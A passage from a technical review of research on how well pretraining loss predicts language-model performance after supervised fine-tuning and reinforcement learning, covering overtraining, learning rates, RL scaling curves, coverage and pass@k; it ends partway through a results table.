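Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a similar reversal when they varied the length of pretraining. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The base model kept improving up to the last checkpoint, at about 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned several checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and again chose among them by AlpacaEval score.

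After SFT, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one at 2.3 trillion, and 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop is small. When they instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the results on images, but scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell.

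The effect did not appear in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the 1B model, so the larger model may not have been trained for long enough to show it.

To look for the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They first added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of each model. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than this damage grew, so extra training still gave a better model after the noise was added. Later, the extra damage outweighed the improvement, and this happened earlier in training when they added more noise.

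The researchers then replaced the noise with SFT on tasks such as mathematics and code, at a fixed learning rate. How far SFT moved the parameters depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pretraining. But the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text, so an update of the same size did more damage. Sharpness explains only part of this, because large changes did much more damage than the curvature predicted.

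Springer and colleagues also prove that the turning point must occur in a simple system, a two-layer linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the error. But it also lets noise affect the network in another direction, which adds at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the error, where $d$ is the network's width and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. Learning the pattern therefore helps the noisy network only if $\sigma$ is greater than $2d\gamma^2$. Each new pattern is weaker than the last, so with enough noise, further training eventually makes the network worse.

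The later OLMo checkpoints had lower learning rates as well as more training tokens, so learning rate decay could also explain the OLMo result. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that decay is the main cause. They examined SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat until decay began and then rose sharply. At the same point, SFT began to lower its general benchmark scores much more. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

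Learning rate decay is probably not the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small runs, and the models with more training were still more fragile, although they had also spent more steps at low rates. Results from Yano and colleagues also suggest that decay is not the only cause. Their 1B models trained on 2 trillion tokens had better benchmark scores before SFT than those trained on 350 billion, but lower scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA after it. This was true even with a constant learning rate, where the score after SFT fell from 35.9 to 34.5 on MMLU and from 43.4 to 38.7 on TruthfulQA. The comparison is imperfect because the longer runs processed four times as many tokens per step and their reported losses were higher.

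### Would better fine-tuning settings remove the effect?

A lower learning rate during SFT changes the parameters less, so careful tuning might prevent the damage. Rofin and colleagues found some support for this in four models with about 1 billion parameters each. Among fine-tuned models with the same loss on the SFT training data, those trained at lower rates had kept more of their general ability. But they did not measure performance on new SFT examples, so we can't tell from their experiment how much a lower rate would reduce it.

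According to Springer and colleagues, whether adjusting the fine-tuning learning rate is enough to prevent decline depends on how the best rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, both performance on the fine-tuned task and general ability can keep improving. If it falls slowly, task performance may improve while general ability declines. If it stays the same, both eventually decline. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, the best rate was lower for models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens than for those pretrained on 350 billion under six of the seven schedules. Reusing an old fine-tuning recipe on a base model with longer pretraining may therefore damage the model unnecessarily.

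Springer and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each of their 30-million-parameter models and show the results for six tasks. Longer pretraining still eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of web text on four of them, but eventually worsened performance on the task itself on only two. Tuning the learning rate therefore usually preserved performance on the fine-tuning task, but often failed to preserve general ability.

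The OLMo-1B result and the advantage of a constant pretraining learning rate both remained after the researchers tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each base model, so untuned rates cannot explain them. But both teams chose the fine-tuning rate by AlpacaEval alone. If they had also considered general benchmarks, they might have chosen lower rates and seen less damage, perhaps with somewhat worse instruction-following. Springer and colleagues also did not test other remedies, such as mixing pretraining text into the SFT data. Untuned rates are harder to rule out for the 50 versions of one model, because Zeng and colleagues do not report their fine-tuning rates. If they used a single rate, it may have suited some versions better than others.

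### Differences in data and size

Developers can rank base models by their benchmark scores instead of their loss. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested how well these rankings hold after SFT when the models differ in their pretraining data. On each of nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, they trained a 240-million-parameter model with 12 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model with 52 billion. They then fine-tuned each model for five passes over Tülu 2's instruction data and tested it on 20 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the scores before and after SFT across the nine mixtures.

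The average correlation between scores before and after SFT was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. At 0.6, the score before SFT accounts for only about a third of the variation after it. Rankings were best preserved on science and commonsense benchmarks, where the average correlations were above 0.5 at both sizes. They were poorly preserved on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and on MultiRC, a reading test, where the correlations were below 0.3. For the smaller models, the correlations were −0.31 on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, and −0.34 on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

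The correlations for single benchmarks are uncertain because each is based on only nine mixtures. A measured value of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The averages are steadier, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. For confidence, the probability that a model gives to the answer it chooses, the average correlation between its values before and after SFT moved in the opposite direction, falling from about 0.7 in the smaller models to 0.4 in the larger ones.

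Which pretraining dataset works better can depend on model size. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, base models with 240 million parameters were 5.0 points more accurate when trained on FineWeb-Edu than on RefinedWeb, a broader web collection. At 1 billion parameters, the FineWeb-Edu models were 4.4 points less accurate. SFT reduced this reversal but did not remove it, so a developer who compared the datasets using only the small models would have picked the worse one for the larger models on these tests.

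Pretraining loss predicts performance after SFT better when the models differ in size. In Yano and colleagues' first experiments, the 8B models had losses between 1.99 and 2.12, and the 1B models had losses between 2.36 and 2.43. After SFT, every 8B model scored above 41% on MMLU, while no 1B model reached 37%. Within each size, however, the model with the highest loss had the best average score.

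## Does pretraining loss predict results after reinforcement learning?

Pretraining loss predicted scores after RL very closely in the most direct test so far. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small chess-playing models with pretraining, SFT and RL, and models with lower pretraining loss almost always finished with higher scores. But all the models learned from the same collection of games and had the same post-training, so the result applies best to one developer's models at different sizes and stages of training, and much less to models from different developers.

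### The chess experiments

Running RL on many language models of different sizes would cost more than most researchers can afford. Chess is cheaper, because small models can learn to play it reasonably well and a program can check every answer exactly. Shen and colleagues wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in games that people had played on the website Lichess. The pretraining loss is the models' error on other games of the same kind.

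SFT then taught the models to write out analysis before choosing a move. For each training puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated several possible continuations of the game. The researchers joined these continuations into a reasoning trace and added the best one as the answer.

In the RL stage, the models were trained on about 62,000 puzzles. Each has a single correct solution, which can be several moves long. The reward was 1 if the model got every move right and 0 otherwise.

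The main RL experiments used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each size, the researchers chose checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, gave them all the same SFT, and ran 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. This produced 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining also scored higher after SFT, which conflicts with the results of several SFT experiments described earlier.

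### A formula for the final score

Shen and colleagues summarised the results in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the model's pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, $L$ is its pretraining loss, $N$ is its number of parameters and $T$ is its number of pretraining tokens. $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the compute used for RL, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, $10^{20}$ FLOP. The first term, $f(L)$, is the score when $C_{\mathrm{RL}} = C_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The second term adjusts that score for more or less RL compute, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase.

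For the first term, the researchers fitted the curve

$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

The curve gives a score of 9% at a loss of 0.60, 24% at 0.50 and 43% at 0.45. The same fall in loss raises the score more when the loss is already low. Going from 0.60 to 0.55 adds about 5 points, while going from 0.50 to 0.45 adds about 19. The gains are limited because loss cannot fall below its irreducible level, estimated at 0.41, where the curve reaches about 68%.

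The gain per tenfold increase, $g$, depends on both pretraining tokens and model size:

$$g(N,T) = \alpha + \beta\log_{10}T + \gamma\log_{10}N$$

The researchers refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised $g$ by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Suppose two models have losses of 0.50 and 0.45, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4 points to the first model's score and 5.5 points to the second's. These slopes are illustrative but close to what the fitted curves imply. The scores before RL come from a separate curve that the researchers fitted.

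| RL compute (FLOP) | Model with loss 0.50 | Model with loss 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 10% | 17% |
| 10¹⁸ | 16% | 32% |
| 10¹⁹ | 20% | 38% |
| 10²⁰ | 24% | 43% |

The gap between the models grows from 7 points before RL to 19 points at the end, so RL amplifies the advantage of the better base model. The formula predicts that the first model would need about $10^{22}$ FLOP of RL to reach the 32% that the second has at $10^{18}$. The exact figure is unreliable because it is far beyond the range of the experiments, but RL clearly could not make up for a much weaker base model in this setting.

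### How accurate the formula is

Across the 36 runs, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and score strengthened from −0.93 after $10^{16}$ FLOP of RL to −0.99 after $10^{20}$. Before RL, the rank correlation was similar, at −0.92, but a fitted curve accounted for only 70% of the variation in scores, compared with 98% after $10^{20}$ FLOP.

The figure of −0.99 needs some caution because it is based on lines fitted to the runs, and many runs were too short to reach $10^{20}$ FLOP. Given the batch sizes and answer lengths that Shen and colleagues report, 5,000 steps of RL on a 50-million-parameter model would use at most about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The scores at $10^{20}$ FLOP for the two smaller model sizes are therefore extrapolations.

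The researchers also tested the formula on runs left out of the fit. When they fitted it to 35 of the 36 runs and supplied the missing run's measured loss, the predicted scores were typically off by 1.0 percentage point. The error rose to 1.9 points when they also had to predict the loss from the model's size and number of tokens. In a harder test, they removed all runs of one size. The error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for each of the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. The 4.8-point error is the best available guide to how the formula would do on bigger models.

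The formula predicts how good a model will be more accurately than how much it will improve during RL. The correlation between $g$ and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84, weaker than the relationship between loss and score. In some runs the score hardly changed, and a flat line at the run's average fitted the results better than the formula.

A mistake in the SFT setup may have exaggerated the effect of loss. SFT used longer sequences than pretraining, and the adjustment meant to prepare the models for them did not take effect. When the researchers corrected this, scores after SFT improved, especially for the smaller models, which tend to have higher losses. The main RL results come from the uncorrected setup, so the mistake may account for part of the smaller models' disadvantage.

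### S-shaped RL curves

The formula has no upper limit, since every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Real RL runs level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe them with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the score before RL and $A$ is the ceiling, the score that the model would approach with unlimited RL. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

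Suppose that a developer tries two RL recipes on a model that starts at 30%. Recipe X has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 4,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Recipe Y has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point after 1,000. With $B$ = 1 for both, the scores are:

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 46% |
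| 16,000 | 54% | 49% |
| 64,000 | 58% | 50% |

A developer who compared the recipes after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Fitting the curve to the early results can help avoid this mistake.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such comparisons, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, for example, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes, such as the order of the training problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

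These comparisons started from the same model, so pretraining loss could not have predicted the difference between 0.52 and 0.61. A developer can use loss to predict results after RL only if the RL recipe stays the same or its effect is already known. The base model still affects results after RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that a much larger model in the same experiments matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

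Shen and colleagues derived their straight line from this S-shaped curve. Over a short stretch, almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line, and the slope of this one is

$$\frac{dR}{d\log_{10}C} = B\ln(10)\,\frac{(R-R_0)(A-R)}{A-R_0}$$

The slope is small near the starting score and near the ceiling, and largest halfway between them. For recipe X, it is about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute at a score of 45%, but about 4 points at 58%. This is why the chess formula fails near saturation. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models with long pretraining soon approached their ceilings, so their slopes were small even though their scores were high.

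Only the 20-million-parameter models trained for long enough to show where they would level off. Across ten of these runs, the estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and a linear fit to pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.73. Loss probably distinguished the best models from the worst well but often ranked similar ones in the wrong order.

### How far RL curves can be extrapolated

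A good fit to the early part of a training run does not show whether scores are near their ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second version with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores from the first 200 steps. Both fits explained more than 99% of the variation on average and were often almost indistinguishable.

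The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one with added coding problems began to level off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for averages across benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, which is an easier test.

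Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the similar fits. In their simplified model, RL shifts probability towards strategies that lead to correct answers. Both curves approximate this process over a limited range, and their error grows at most with the square of that range.

The choice of performance measure can determine whether RL looks predictable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents without any pretraining on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They measured performance by the average game score and by an Elo rating, which depends on how often one agent outscores another on the same game levels. The Elo rating rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. A trend fitted to runs of up to $10^{17}$ FLOP predicted win rates to within about 6 percentage points at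 $10^{18}$ FLOP and about 11 points at $10^{19}$. The average game score was much harder to extrapolate.

A steady overall trend can include temporary reversals. In Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and better again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues think the reversal happened because the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon, which earned more reward. The switch did not require a larger model, and the smaller one had played more of the game for the same compute. The researchers doubt that one scaling law can cover all RL tasks. Their agents differ greatly from language models, but language models may also give up one skill for another during RL.

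### How to divide compute between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a better base model and more RL. Shen and colleagues compared different splits of the same total compute between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the extra RL made possible by stopping pretraining early did not make up for the weaker base model.

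The formula helps explain why the best RL share of the compute budget is neither very small nor very large. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4 points, each doubling adds about 1.2. Doubling the RL share from 5% to 10% reduces pretraining compute by only about 5%. Doubling it from 30% to 60% adds the same 1.2 points but reduces pretraining compute by 43%, which usually lowers the score by more than 1.2 points. As the total budget grows, each further increase in pretraining lowers the loss by less, so RL can take a larger share.

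The researchers also used the formula to estimate the best split for several model sizes. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. These percentages are rough because quite different splits gave almost the same predicted score, but the whole range of good splits moved towards more RL as the budget grew. RL had an advantage only on pass@1, and extra pretraining often improved pass@16 more.

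For comparison, Khatri and colleagues report that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. The chess results do not show that this was too little, since the best share depends on the task and the training method. Results also depend on how a developer divides the RL compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) found that the best balance between generating answers, updating the model and running a reward model depends on the model's size, the reward and the evaluation.

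### Tests on language models

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on a language model with about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, about 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They trained each checkpoint through a short final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero, so differences in learning-rate decay could not explain the results. They then gave all 14 the same SFT on worked solutions and the same RL on mathematics problems.

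The pattern was similar to the one in chess. Checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after RL, and the relationship became tighter as RL compute increased. Checkpoints with more pretraining also improved faster.

This test is weaker than the chess experiments because all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run. Loss fell as the number of training tokens rose, so token count might have predicted the final scores just as well. Neither test varied the pretraining data, and both measured loss on text similar to that data. Earlier experiments on base models found that changing the data can greatly alter the relationship between loss and benchmark performance. Shen and colleagues' results don't show whether RL would reduce this effect.

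RL can also help long before pretraining is complete. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from high-quality mathematics data, and applied RL directly to intermediate checkpoints. In the abstract of an earlier version, they reported substantial gains after 25% of pretraining. The later paper includes a gain after 8%, or 4 billion tokens, when RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on this measure.

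The earliest gains depended on the random seed. At checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a great deal while others, identical except for the seed, did not improve at all. The researchers' blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reports that the published GSM8K results for these checkpoints are the best of four runs. The good and bad runs had almost identical rewards during training, so a developer would have needed separate test problems to tell them apart.

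On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, RL added 5 to 10 points but never matched SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to improve this. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher both before and after RL, but it did not gain more from RL than the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining produced much larger gains. This fits the chess result that pretraining tokens affect the rate of improvement more than model size does, and suggests that the content of those tokens matters too.

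These results are compatible with the chess finding that RL is a poor use of compute on very early checkpoints. Bansal and colleagues ran RL until the scores stopped improving, to see whether it could work at all. Shen and colleagues compared RL with using the same amount of compute for more pretraining.

Longer pretraining eventually brings smaller benefits after RL. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters on educational web pages. They then mid-trained the models in the table on 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical, and applied the same SFT and RL to each. The scores are averages over two sets of mathematics problems.

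| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Score after SFT | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 80 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 160 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 320 | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 40 | 22.0% | 27.8% |

Quadrupling the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining tokens added only about 2 points to its score after RL. Gains were much larger earlier in pretraining. With SFT alone, for example, its majority-vote score over 16 answers rose from 8% at 20 billion tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but reached only 17% at 320 billion. On tasks outside mathematics, several scores fell when pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens.

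Shen and colleagues argue that such flattening is expected if loss determines the score after RL, because loss also falls more slowly as pretraining gets longer. This does not explain why some scores fell, or why the 4-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 1-billion-parameter one when both had trained on 80 billion tokens. A larger model normally has a lower loss after the same number of tokens, so this pair is probably an exception to the rule that lower loss goes with a higher score, although a difference of 2.3 points between single runs could be chance.

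Mid-training had a larger effect than most of these changes in pretraining. After SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 6% on a corrected version of GSM8K without mid-training and 21% with mid-training on the best mixture. RL lowered some scores without mid-training, and its benefit tended to grow as Qi and colleagues added more mathematical text, while the models' scores on general multiple-choice tests gradually declined. Their loss on general web text may well have risen too. If so, ranking the models by that loss would have favoured those that were worse at mathematics after RL.

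## Why do the studies disagree, and what predicts better than loss?

The studies disagree mainly because some compare models of very different strength and others compare models that are nearly equal. A training choice can also raise loss but make later training work better, so the model with higher loss can end up better. In those cases, the best-tested alternative is pass@k at a large k. Loss can also predict well if developers measure it on text close to the final task.

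### The spread of losses

Suppose that every model's final score $S$ depends on its loss $L$ in the same way:

$$S = a - 100L + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to the loss. If the losses have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the scores have a variance of $(100\sigma)^2 + 5^2$, and the covariance of loss and score is $-100\sigma^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

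$$r = \frac{-100\sigma^2}{\sigma\sqrt{(100\sigma)^2+5^2}} = \frac{-100\sigma}{\sqrt{10{,}000\,\sigma^2+25}}$$

The correlation is $-30/\sqrt{925}$, or −0.99, for $\sigma = 0.3$ and $-1/\sqrt{26}$, or −0.20, for $\sigma = 0.01$. In both groups, a loss lower by a tenth of a nat raises the score by 10 points on average, yet a researcher studying the first group would report near-perfect prediction and one studying the second would report almost none. If losses and noise both follow bell curves, the model with the lower loss scores higher in 95% of pairs from the first group and 56% of pairs from the second.

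This explains part of the contrast between the chess experiments, whose models ranged from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and Zeng and colleagues' comparison of 50 versions of a single model. It also fits *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which found that, across base models from different families, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted scores after fine-tuning.

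Benchmark scores have the same problem when models are nearly equal, and such small gaps give a developer almost no guidance. In *Trajectory Soup* (2026), three similar models averaged 61.11, 60.67 and 60.67 after SFT, and the top scorer was not the model that had been best after mid-training. Two smaller models in the same paper, which differed only in the random order of their training data, scored 49.49 and 49.55.

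However, a narrow spread cannot explain every failure. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the share of pairs won by the lower-loss model falls toward half, but never below it. Zeng and colleagues found that the lower-loss model won only 33% to 38% of pairs. With bell-shaped distributions, that corresponds to a correlation of about +0.4 to +0.5 between loss and final score, so models with higher loss tended to score better.

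### Choices that raise both the loss and the final score

Such a reversal requires a difference between the models that moves loss and final score in the same direction. Suppose half the models use a higher learning rate, which raises their loss by 0.02 but adds 5 points after fine-tuning because their parameters are less fragile. By the formula above, the extra loss lowers their scores by 2 points, so these models lead by 3 on average. With the same noise as before, if we compare one model from each half, the one with lower loss scores higher only 34% of the time.

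The same bonus would hardly affect a comparison between models of different sizes. If a larger model has a loss 0.4 lower, it leads by 40 points, or by 35 if only the smaller model gets the bonus. The two results are therefore compatible, since loss could predict the effect of size very well but be misleading about the effect of the learning rate.

The learning-rate and fine-tuning experiments described earlier are probably examples of this. More evidence comes from *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, which tested three ways to reach flatter regions of the loss: large learning rates, a shorter period of learning-rate decay, and sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. In models with 20 million to 150 million parameters, these methods improved results after post-training on five datasets and reduced forgetting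 by up to 80%. A short phase of sharpness-aware training on an existing 1-billion-parameter OLMo model reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

### What RL amplifies

Models with the same loss can also differ because of their training data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied this by pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and several sets of solved problems. Of these sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in a distinct style. The solutions in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell from an answer's format which dataset it resembled. They then ran RL directly on the pretrained models, using problems from GSM8K and a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

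A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets switched to the TinyGSM format for nearly all its answers before finishing its first pass through the RL problems. Pass@1 rose most during this switch, and pass@64 fell towards the end of training. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

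Small changes to the pretraining mix could change which answer format dominated after RL. One model was pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before RL, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but RL shifted it to the TinyGSM format. A second model, pretrained with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar split. RL shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, and it finished with a lower score than the first model.

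The second model did not move to TinyGSM, although it would have if RL simply increased the share of whichever format succeeded more often. Zhao and colleagues describe this result as a failure and report that RL favoured the best-performing format in most runs. The outcome also depended on model size, with the 150-million-parameter models usually settling on TinyGSM code and the 1-billion-parameter models tending towards ordinary language. A developer who tests data on a small model could therefore choose the wrong data for a larger one.

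Pretraining loss averages over every format, so two models can have the same loss even if one predicts code better and the other predicts written explanations better. RL could then amplify a good format in one model and a poor format in the other. This is an inference from the experiment, which varied the data and did not set out to match the models' losses.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) came closer to testing equal models. They made six branches from one partly pretrained checkpoint and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of the tokens already used to train the checkpoint. After identical SFT, the branches scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. But their results were very different after identical further training with either RL or direct preference optimization,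 which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

Checkpoints from a single run can differ in a similar way. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used a set of small tests to choose a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens. After post-training on mathematics, that checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and did much better than the checkpoint at 4.9 trillion tokens. It also generalised better than the final checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, although the later training improved performance on tasks like those in the training data.

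One possible reason the studies disagree is that a balanced pretraining mix can create abilities that appear only after post-training. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) found this in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a theoretical analysis of simple transformers that learn linear regression. Their model of RL leaves out sampling, so it explains little about how RL selects between formats.

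### Coverage

Average loss can also hide how often a model has almost no chance of producing a good answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a quantity called the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm D}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm D}(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm D}$ is the distribution of the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the model. They assume that the training data contains good answers reasonably often. The profile is the share of answers from the data to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their probability under $\pi_{\mathrm D}$. A smaller value is better, despite the name.

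The average logarithm of the same ratio is the KL divergence, which here equals the model's loss on whole answers minus the irreducible part. Coverage depends instead on how often the ratio is extreme.

Suppose every problem has exactly one good answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 10% on every problem. Model B gives it 90% on four-fifths of the problems, but 0.01% on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
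|---|---|---|
| Loss per answer (nats) | 2.30 | 1.93 |
| Pass@1 | 10% | 72% |
| Pass@64 | 99.9% | 80.1% |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{64}$ | 0% | 20% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better with one try. But model A can solve almost every problem within 64 tries, so it may be the better starting point for RL. Many RL methods sample a group of answers to each problem and reinforce those that do better than the group's average. In a group of eight, model A has a 57% chance of at least one success on any problem. On model B's hard problems, that chance is about 0.08%, so RL would almost never have a correct answer to reinforce.

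Loss can also make a model look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues consider a rare answer that doesn't occur in the training data. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives this answer a probability of zero, so its expected loss is infinite, even though it fails only on the small share of cases where that answer occurs.

Low loss guarantees some coverage, since $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}/(\ln N - 1)$, but the guarantee is weak for long answers. If a model's excess loss is 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is 50 nats. At $N = 64$, the upper bound on the uncovered share is then about 1,580%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%.

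Their main theorem explains why next-token training can still give good coverage. A model that gives a training answer less than $1/N$ of its true probability loses at least $\ln N$ of log-likelihood on that answer. A model that did this often would fit the training data worse than the true distribution does, so it could not be the best-fitting model. The theorem uses this to put an upper limit on the uncovered share. The limit shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and part of it also shrinks as $N$ grows. It does not depend directly on answer length, so coverage can improve with fewer examples than loss needs.

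The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues also analyse ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model a little after each example. They show that coverage under this method can still get worse as answers get longer, and that rescaling the updates removes this dependence on length in their simplified models.

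In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the loss, measured as KL divergence, kept falling during training, but coverage got worse at some points. Both predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Developers usually cannot calculate the coverage profile because they don't know the true probabilities in $\pi_{\mathrm D}$. Instead, they can estimate pass@k by sampling answers and checking them.

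### Pass@k and loss on worked solutions

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested such alternatives on language models. The team trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours, and measured their average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. All the predictors are measured on a model after SFT and before RL, so they can help a developer choose an SFT version but do not directly compare base models.

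The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores after RL. In the first two rows, the SFT versions differ in how many examples they were trained on and how often those examples were repeated. In the last two, they differ in which examples were used, such as the shortest, the longest or a random selection.

| What differed in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Loss on held-out solutions | Pass@64 |
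|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
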